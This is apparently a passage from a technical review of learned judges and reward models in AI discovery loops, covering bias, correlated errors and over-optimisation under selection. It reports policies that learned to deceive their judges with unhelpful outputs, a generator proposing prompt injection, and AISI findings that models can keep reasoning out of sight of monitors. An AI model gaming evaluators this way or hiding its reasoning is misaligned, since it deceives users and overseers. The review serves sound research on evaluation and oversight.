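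Bao and colleagues gave the same criteria to three prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation. The judges scored most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference.

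Part of the mismatch comes from the scientists, because some rate generously and others harshly. Usually only one author rated each idea, so nobody knows how well a second expert would have agreed. If two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.5, even a judge that predicted the average expert rating perfectly could reach a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with a single expert's ratings.

Comparing two ideas rated by the same scientist removes differences in how generously scientists rate. Bao and colleagues set aside 5,000 such pairs, with no ties, and counted how often each method picked the idea the scientist had rated higher.

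| Method | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prompted judges, scoring each idea alone | 36–41% | 43–55% | 30–43% |
| The same judges, comparing the two ideas directly | 56–59% | 60–61% | 53–61% |
| Three existing reward models | 50–53% | 51–55% | 47–51% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 64% |

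The judges often gave both ideas the same score, which could never agree with a scientist's preference, so the figures below 50% don't mean that they usually preferred the wrong idea. A judge that ties on 40% of pairs and is right on 60% of the rest scores only 36%. Direct comparison forces a choice and uses more of the information in the judge model, which supports Co-Scientist's use of matches between ideas. But the direct verdicts changed considerably when the team swapped the order of the two ideas or asked which was worse instead of which was better.

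### Training a judge on expert ratings

The reward models in the last two rows started from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(a) − r(b) − λm),

where a is the idea that the scientist rated higher, r is the model's reward, m is the gap between the two ratings, λ sets how much that gap counts, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Without the λm term, σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the predicted chance that the scientist prefers a, the same kind of formula as an Elo expected score. The extra term demands a wider gap between rewards when the ratings are further apart. With λ at 1 and a reward difference of 2, the loss is 0.31 if the ratings differ by one point and 2.13 if they differ by four.

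Bao and colleagues compare these models with human peer reviewers. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, one reviewer's scores put two papers in the same order as another's 61% of the time. The trained models exceeded that figure in biology and social science. But the conference reviewers judged whole papers, and the two papers in a comparison usually had different reviewers. The reward model compares two ideas rated by one scientist, and its prompt includes that scientist's hypotheses. The model learned something about scientists' taste, but the comparison does not show that it predicts a scientist's opinion better than a colleague would.

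Access to the scientist's hypotheses may matter a great deal, because authors rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel, and were more willing to adopt them. Part of a reward model's accuracy could therefore come from measuring how closely an idea resembles the scientist's own. A discovery loop that used the model to select for feasibility and probability might favour ideas close to what the chosen scientist already thinks. The rated probability that an idea was true also affected willingness to adopt it more than twice as strongly as novelty did, so a loop that selected for expected adoption would probably favour cautious ideas too.

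The three prompted judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may match scientists' judgments more closely. The JudgeBench results give reason to expect improvement on questions that careful reasoning can settle. The MT-Bench results suggest that agreement on matters of taste may improve more slowly.

### Expert opinion before and after the work

Even perfect agreement with experts would be of limited value if the experts cannot tell which ideas will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether they can, using ideas for new ways of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written 19. The team randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out and writing a short paper. Human reviewers had rated the ideas at the start, and 58 reviewers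 then rated the finished projects without knowing whether the agent or a person had produced each idea.

| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

AI ideas had a clear lead before the projects were carried out and were slightly behind afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the larger fall in scores for AI ideas is statistically significant. Early reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Later reviewers saw the results and also noticed missing baselines, high costs and weak experiments. In six projects, the researchers replaced an AI idea's proposed study of human participants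 with an automatic evaluation, but leaving those projects out did not change the finding.

On most measures, an idea's rating beforehand was only weakly correlated with its rating afterwards. For AI ideas, the excitement ratings had a moderate negative correlation. A learned judge that exactly reproduced the early reviewers' ratings would have preferred the AI ideas and had little success in picking the best projects.

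Si and colleagues studied one narrow kind of research and an older generator, so the ratings may not fall by the same amount elsewhere. Their second set of ratings is still expert opinion, though the reviewers had experimental results to consult. But the study gives a good reason to train and test judges on results wherever results exist.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to read descriptions of two methods from published AI papers and predict which does better on most of a set of benchmarks. Existing models, including OpenAI's o3, scored close to 50%, even when they could look up earlier papers. After training on 6,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 with the same search tool was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

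The team tested every pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so the scores may understate the untrained models' ability. For example, a model that answers inconsistently on a quarter of the pairs and correctly on 68% of the rest would score only 51%.

On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts on 22 (48.9%). With a sample this small, the system's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%. The cleanest test used unpublished ideas from the same pool that Si and colleagues used. The system was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%), and guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, and 77% may be too optimistic for new ideas.

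Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and accuracy fell to 48%. The version that worked gives only a verdict, and they describe the system as a black box. They ran hundreds of checks for shortcuts and found it mostly robust, with a slight preference for longer and more complex ideas. Someone using it in a discovery loop could measure its accuracy but would have no explanation of why a particular idea lost.

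*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that efficient models trained on past outcomes can match or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas to predict which will succeed. Training on past results may therefore improve a judge more than using a larger model would.

Newer general models can make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight small machine-learning tasks. Five models then predicted each new score from the code, its current score and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its R² was 0.49, meaning predicted and actual changes shared about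 half their variation. GPT-6 Astra reached 76% and an R² of 0.38.

The R² values indicate how much a loop would gain by running only the judge's top choice. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the top choice from a large batch will on average have √R² of the best idea's advantage over an average idea. That is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five. Using a judge this way could save many training runs, though R² varied by task. For Opus 5.5, it was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

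A judge's errors can also remove the most surprising ideas. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights in the starting classifier, though it expected the change to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by one standard deviation. A loop that ran only the changes with good predictions would not have tested this one.

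Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, so that the data would cover both improvements and declines. In most loops, every candidate is an attempt at improvement, so the candidates probably differ less from one another, which would make them harder to rank. They also ran each change only once, so some of the apparent prediction errors may come from noise in the training runs.

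Language models also predict results better when they are given knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports tests on more than 2,600 experiments in nine AI research settings. Adding this knowledge raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, and it could help more than switching to another model. A loop already stores the results of its experiments, so its archive could supply the knowledge.

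Evidence from the natural sciences is less encouraging. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested whether frontier models could predict if particular scientific advances would occur. The models were right 43.5% to 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Forecasting an advance is harder than comparing two experiments, because the advance also depends on who does the work and when.

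*SciPredict* (2026) instead tests whether models and human experts can predict the outcomes of described experiments. The experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable, but only 5% of the time on those they thought needed a physical experiment. They could tell which questions needed an experiment, whereas the models could not reliably tell when their own predictions were trustworthy. A judge in a discovery loop needs that ability to decide which candidates to test.

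### Position, length and self-preference

Judges can also favor an answer because of its position, whatever the subject. Norman and colleagues measured this bias by showing each pair in both orders and checking how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Order can matter more on harder questions. For the median judge, swapping the answers changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, although Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench.

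Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias but was also the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself. In the safety argument, reproducible scores are part of transparency. A learned judge can give reproducible scores and still choose partly by position, so a second run with the options in the same order would not expose the bias.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle both images and text, found that length biased judges more than position did when the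 longer answer had the same meaning as the shorter one.

Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. A correlation across ordinary answers mixes the effect of length with that of quality, while adding words without changing the meaning isolates the effect of length. The second method better matches the risk in a loop, because a generator can lengthen a candidate without improving it, as the padding attacks on process reward models did.

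Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own work highly may have done better work. MM-JudgeBias found that judges tended to score their own answers higher, while Judging the Judges found that preferences varied and did not always follow the judge's own model family. Bansal and colleagues compared several models' predictions for the same idea, which controls for the idea's quality. After they also adjusted for each model's general optimism, models were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, well within the margin of error. Self-preference seems to depend on the task, and may be small when the judge has to predict a measurable result.

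### Errors that the judge shares with the generator

A judge that isn't biased toward the generator's work can still miss its mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two judges each answer the same questions, also get 80 right, and accept the generator's answer when it matches their own. For simplicity, assume that when a judge and the generator are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Judge A's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, so 4 of its 20 fall on questions the generator also got wrong, and it accepts those 4 wrong answers. Judge B shares 16 of its 20 mistakes with the generator, so it accepts 16 wrong answers.

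| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Generator's mistakes caught | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 6% | 17% |

Judges A and B are equally accurate, both at answering the questions and at judging the answers, but A catches four times as many of the generator's mistakes. A also rejects more correct answers, which wastes effort, but the wrong answers that B accepts enter the archive as successes, and the loop builds on them.

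Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap. The simplest version of their approach, taken from earlier work, is

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Judge A and the generator are both right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so c_obs is also 0.68 and k is 0. For judge B, c_obs is 0.92 and k is 0.75. The version that Goel and colleagues developed also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

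Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the team controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order. The study shows a correlation, and the team notes that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

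A benchmark average can easily hide this problem, because it covers mistakes from many sources, while a loop's judge mostly has to catch the mistakes of one generator. A better test would be to count how many wrong candidates from that generator the judge accepts. Many loops also use models from the same source as generator and judge, as Co-Scientist and MADE do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more errors.

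A judge from a different developer may still share the mistakes of the model it judges. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Better models make fewer mistakes, but another strong model may be less likely to catch those that remain. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with systems called decision models at applying written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model tested, even when they used more reasoning. Possible causes include shared training data, unclear criteria and disagreement among the human raters, but the study could not separate them.

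## What search does to an imperfect judge

A judge can be accurate on ordinary candidates and still be wrong about the ones a search selects. A discovery loop keeps the candidates that score highest, which favours both good candidates and those the judge overrates. Most accuracy tests use candidates that weren't selected for their scores, so they include few that the judge badly overrates.

### Selecting on noisy scores

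Suppose a judge's score is a candidate's merit plus a random error. Merit and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This judge picks the better of two random candidates 75% of the time. If a loop uses it to score 1,000 candidates, the largest overestimate averages about 3.2, so the judge probably overrates at least one candidate by more than three standard deviations.

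Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real:

expected merit = score × Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal variances, half of the winner's apparent lead is error. The top score among 1,000 candidates averages about 4.6, so the winner's merit averages only 2.3. The best candidate in the pool has a merit of about 3.2, but the loop usually misses it.

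Noise of this kind weakens selection, but a higher score still means higher expected merit. The quality of the selected candidate therefore keeps rising as the pool grows, though more slowly than its score does.

Scoring each candidate several times helps if the errors are independent. Averaging four scores per candidate cuts the error variance to a quarter. With 1,000 judge calls, scoring 250 candidates four times each gives a winner with an average merit of about 2.5, compared with 2.3 from scoring 1,000 candidates once each.

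Lucky scores also slow later rounds, as in OpenEvolve. Suppose the archive holds a winner with a score of 4.6 and a merit of 2.3. A new candidate with a merit of 3.3 is one standard deviation better, but it would beat the recorded score only about 10% of the time. Rescoring the survivors in each round avoids this. Co-Scientist's tournament does something similar by continuing to compare its top hypotheses in new matches.

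### When a few errors are enormous

Errors that follow a bell curve are almost never huge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

If merit and error both follow the bell curve above, a candidate with a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to have a merit of 5 and an error of 5 as a merit of 0 and an error of 10. A very high score is therefore good evidence of merit. If errors instead exceed x with probability 1/x², one candidate in 100 has an error above 10, but only one in 3.5 million has a merit above 5. Nearly every candidate with a score of 10 or more then has ordinary merit and a large error.

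Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for a loop that keeps every candidate scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent of merit and have a heavy enough tail, the survivors' average merit returns to that of unselected candidates as the threshold rises. If the tail is light enough and merit has no upper limit, the survivors' average merit grows without limit. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives similar results for best-of-n selection. Under heavy-tailed errors, quality peaks and then returns to the unselected average, faster when the tail is heavier. Under bell-curve errors, quality keeps improving, but very slowly.

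Many language-model judges score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, which limits the size of any one error. This limit prevents the extreme case in the theorem, but it gives little protection if a bad candidate can reach the top of the scale.

### Flaws that search can find and repeat

A systematic flaw in the judge raises the score of every candidate that has a certain feature. Rescoring doesn't remove the error, and the generator can reproduce the feature. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a feature that makes the judge give full marks to bad work. A test on 200 ordinary candidates has an 82% chance of including none of these, and one mistake in 200 would barely change the measured accuracy. A loop that samples 5,000 candidates has a 99% chance of finding at least one. That candidate would score at or near the top and could become a parent, and its descendants would probably share the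 feature.

A judge's rule can also be right for ordinary candidates and wrong for extreme ones. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout a judge's training data, so the judge learns to reward length. Selection then pushes answers past the point where extra length helps.

How far a judge's scores spread can matter as much as its accuracy. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a judge whose scores follow one bell curve for correct answers, with mean μ(c) and standard deviation σ(c), and another for wrong answers, with μ(w) and σ(w). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves accuracy and then reduces it. The turn comes at roughly

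n* = exp((μ(c) − μ(w))² / (2(σ(w) − σ(c))²)).

Three invented judges illustrate this:

| Judge | Average lead of correct answers | Spread of scores, correct and wrong | Prefers a correct answer to a wrong one | Best-of-n turns harmful near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 and 1.5 | 71% | n = 7 |
| B | 1 | 1.27 and 1.27 | 71% | never |
| C | 2 | 1.0 and 1.5 | 87% | n = 3,000 |

Judges A and B are equally good at telling a random correct answer from a random wrong one. A loop could safely use B to choose among thousands of candidates, but with A it should stop after a handful.

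### Curves for over-optimisation

To compare searches, researchers measure how far selection has moved the results from what the generator would write without it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the factor by which selection has made each output more or less likely, and averages the logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs. For best-of-n the distance is

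KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms and assuming no ties. It is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so 62 times as many candidates only about triple the distance.

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation with GPT-3 models in 2022. People's judgments were too expensive to collect on the necessary scale, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the "true" reward. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its preferences and then did the selecting. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the true reward followed

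- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to earn higher scores.

The coefficients α and β depend on the judge. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. Lowering β to 0.15 moves the peak to about 180,000 candidates but raises the true reward there only from 1.25 to 1.67.

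Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. Normally distributed noise could not explain the fall, which they attribute mainly to judges scoring candidates unlike their training data. Larger judges had smaller β. A larger generator gained less from selection but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

Later work has confirmed the general pattern in these measurements and revised some details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the rise and fall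 is not universal, since stronger selection from a frozen generator can also make true reward rise throughout, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found a rule for training data that the 2022 study had not. The authors treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. With best-of-n up to 8,192, the highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%. In their theory, the distance a search can usefully cover also grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

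### Training against judges that reason

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might fail once models could actively manipulate a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) found models that had learned to do so. The team used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a stronger reference judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 of those scores. Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges were also trained on the reference judge's written reasoning.

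The team then used each judge's scores to train policies, which are models that write answers. The policies started from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the reference judge scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Before this training, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

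| Judge used for training | Agreement | What happened to the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Exploited the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Exploited the judge |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Exploited the judge |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on it | 85.9 | Reference scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on it | 89.3 | Reference scores kept rising |

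Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges mostly reached the maximum score from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty on distance from the starting model prevented it. Agreement on ordinary answers predicted the outcome poorly, since the judge with the highest agreement in the table was also exploited.

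The reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, but this rise was a different kind of failure. When Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it consistently deceived the judge. The outputs did not do what the user had asked, but model judges rated them as good answers. The team rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to catch this, without success.

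The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 scored this policy at 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but at only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Policies based on the other two models did not do as well, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

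Judges trained on the reference judge's reasoning probably learned its errors too, so a policy that exploited those errors got high scores from both. This makes a stronger model less reliable as a held-out check, especially if the loop's own judge learned from that model.

When the generator is frozen, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely. If the generator writes a certain deceptive text once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 would return it at most once in a million rounds. Reinforcement learning, however, changes the generator. A slightly misleading answer that earns a slightly higher score becomes more common, and the next step builds on it. After hundreds of steps, the model can regularly write things that it almost never wrote at the start.

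Evolutionary loops fall between these two cases, because the weights stay fixed but each round builds on earlier winners. Ten rounds of best-of-16 can add up to a distance of about 18, while one round of best-of-160, which uses the same number of candidates, reaches 4.1. So a low n in each round doesn't guarantee low pressure over a whole run.

### How false positives limit repeated sampling

Some loops use a judge only to accept or reject answers, and keep sampling until it accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this cannot fix a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers, because more samples make it more likely that the judge accepts something without making the accepted answer more likely to be correct.

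Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for choosing at random among the accepted answers to one problem. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, τ the share of correct ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. With a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p), the chance of ending with a correct answer after N samples is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

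The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves a ceiling of a/s. If 10% of candidates are correct and the judge accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong ones, the chance of success is 9% with one sample, 43% with ten, and never more than 50%. The ceiling falls quickly as correct candidates become rarer:

| Share of candidates that are correct | Ceiling on success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
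| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

This is discouraging for discovery, where good candidates are usually rare. A judge that works well on exam questions may be almost useless for finding a breakthrough that appears once in 1,000 attempts. The limit applies just as much to incomplete software tests as to learned judges, but not to a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof.

Stroebl and colleagues tested the idea on short programming tasks, using each benchmark's original tests as the judge and a more thorough set to determine which answers were correct. Among answers that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested,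 even ignoring the cost of computing. Models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so answers accepted later came mainly from hard tasks, where more of them were wrong.

Iyengar's later experiment confirmed that false positives cause a plateau, and found that wrong answers from stronger models are more likely to pass. On the HumanEval tasks, the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because weak models produce more wrong answers. Suppose the tests pass every correct answer. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, 12% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, only 3% of its accepted answers are wrong. But anyone who upgrades a generator should measure the judge's error rates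 again, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, and a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Taking a majority vote over nine judge calls instead of using one therefore made almost no difference. On the science questions of GPQA, where mistakes overlapped less, the majority vote raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

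Keeping the highest-scoring answer instead of any accepted answer can raise or lower the ceiling on accuracy, because accuracy then depends on how often the top-scoring answers are right. In the same study, the answer scored highest by a combination of judges and reward models was right on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On GPQA it was right on about 43%, less than with a single judge call.

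### Is the pressure in discovery loops strong enough to matter?

Whether selection pressure is modest depends on the judge as well as on the number of candidates. Many discovery loops may apply only modest pressure. Zhao and colleagues describe the pressure in MADE as stable and effective, and JET's short search produced real gains. The policies in the March 2026 study needed hundreds of training steps before their use of a deceptive strategy rose sharply. But AlphaEvolve's searches can be much longer, and even MADE's 16 candidates per task would be too many for judge A above.

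*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) provides evidence from a real loop with a frozen generator. The generator wrote 414 programs for solving logic puzzles, and the loop ranked them using 42 scoring programs that it developed along the way. One scorer used a formula that predicted performance on large puzzles from results on smaller ones. It ranked one program second, although the team had tested that program only on puzzles with up to 320 variables. A weighted vote of all the scorers ranked the same program 172nd. In a separate experiment, however, a run that used only this formula found the fastest solver of all. On puzzles with 1,810 variables, that solver needed 68,000 steps, compared with 113,000 for the best solver from the voting system. A second run with the same formula did much worse. An exploitable scorer can still guide a search to a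 real discovery, provided someone tests the winners properly.

Another reply is that a language model writes the candidates, so a loop rarely meets the strange inputs that produce enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked close to a bell curve, whereas its scores for random strings were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only ones that the Llama model would essentially never write. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows theoretically that, for a class of moderately heavy-tailed scores, best-of-n avoids the worst failures that reinforcement learning can produce.

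This evidence has gaps. The theorems about selection assume that errors are independent of merit, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably false in practice. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Drawing candidates from a model also protects mainly against gibberish, because persuasive but wrong arguments are ordinary text that capable models write fluently. In the three-guards puzzle, AlphaEvolve's generator proposed prompt injection without any change to its weights.

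There is stronger evidence that better judges move the turning point. Larger reward models moved it in 2022, as did larger judges without reasoning in 2026, and more training data raised the best achievable result in the study by Aouad and colleagues. Careful selection can also help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that a pessimistic rule for choosing among candidates has advantages over ordinary best-of-n. But the gains from data are slow, and a better judge can make the turning point harder to see. In the March 2026 study, the reference judge's scores for the most successful policy improved steadily, and the deception could be discovered only by reading the answers.

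## What can still be inspected and what is still limited

A judge's scores can rise while the real results get worse, so the safety of a loop with a learned judge depends on what people can still inspect and which limits still hold. The safety argument relies on six properties: people can read the selection rule, reproduce the scores and trace the record of a run; they fix the target and the budget in advance; and the scorer neither plans nor acts. A learned judge greatly weakens some of these properties but barely affects others.

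### Reading the selection rule

The cap set scorer's decision rule is its five lines of code, so if the function returns 8 for four points listed twice, anyone can trace the error to the missing check for duplicates.

A loop with a learned judge also contains plenty of readable text, including the judge's prompt, its rubric, the debates it writes and the code that turns its answers into scores. The formulas behind MADE's fitness and Co-Scientist's Elo ratings are simple, but their inputs are verdicts that a model computes with billions of learned weights. The rubric only partly determines those verdicts. Two models with the same rubric can give the same hypothesis a 4 and an 8, and reading the rubric won't settle which score is right.

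How much transparency people lose depends on the question the judge is asked. If the question is "Does the chart have a title?", a person can predict the verdict and easily check it. If it is "Is this hypothesis plausible?", a person can tell very little about how the judge will weigh an elegant mechanism against a missing control experiment. A loop that asks many narrow questions keeps more of its judging criteria readable, but a checklist may leave out the quality people wanted a judge to assess.

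### Whether stated reasons explain verdicts

Most judges can write out their reasons, but these may not make up for the unreadable weights, because a reason can be sensible, and even true of the candidate, without being what produced the verdict. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it names what actually produced the verdict.

Swapping the order of two candidates is a simple way to check a judge's explanations. Suppose a judge prefers A when A comes first, citing A's rigour, and prefers B when B comes first, citing B's clarity. Both remarks may be fair, but order or chance decided the result, and the judge cited neither. The erratic judge in Brown and colleagues' bijection experiments is a more extreme case, because no property of a program can explain why its score changes from one reading to the next.

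Reasoning written before the verdict looks more promising than reasoning written after, because the model can use it to reach the verdict. But Wen and colleagues' predictor of AI experiments did much worse when they trained it to reason in writing first, so the written reasoning did not capture whatever the successful version had learned.

Newer models also depend less on writing their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests frontier models, studies this under the name of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report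 behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could solve only problems that would take about six minutes at most. Comparing two short hypotheses may well take less work than a 40-minute problem, so a judge could choose a winner before writing any reasons.

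Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they do so less reliably over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly instructed the models to do this in its tests and has no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use. The tests also had models solve problems rather than judge. The results make it more plausible that a judge could decide for reasons it doesn't state, but they don't measure how often this happens.

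An auditor could directly test whether a judge's critique explains its score by editing the proposal and having it scored again. Suppose a proposal gets 5 out of 10 and the critique cites a missing control experiment. The auditor can add the experiment and get a new score, then restore the original and change something the critique didn't mention, such as the tone. If the control experiment raises the score to 5.2 and a more confident tone raises it to 7, the critique was fair but had little to do with the score.

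A judge's stated reasons can help the generator even when they don't reflect how the judge reached its verdict. They are best treated as claims about the candidate, which people can check, and only as weak evidence about how the judge works.

### Finding biases from the outside

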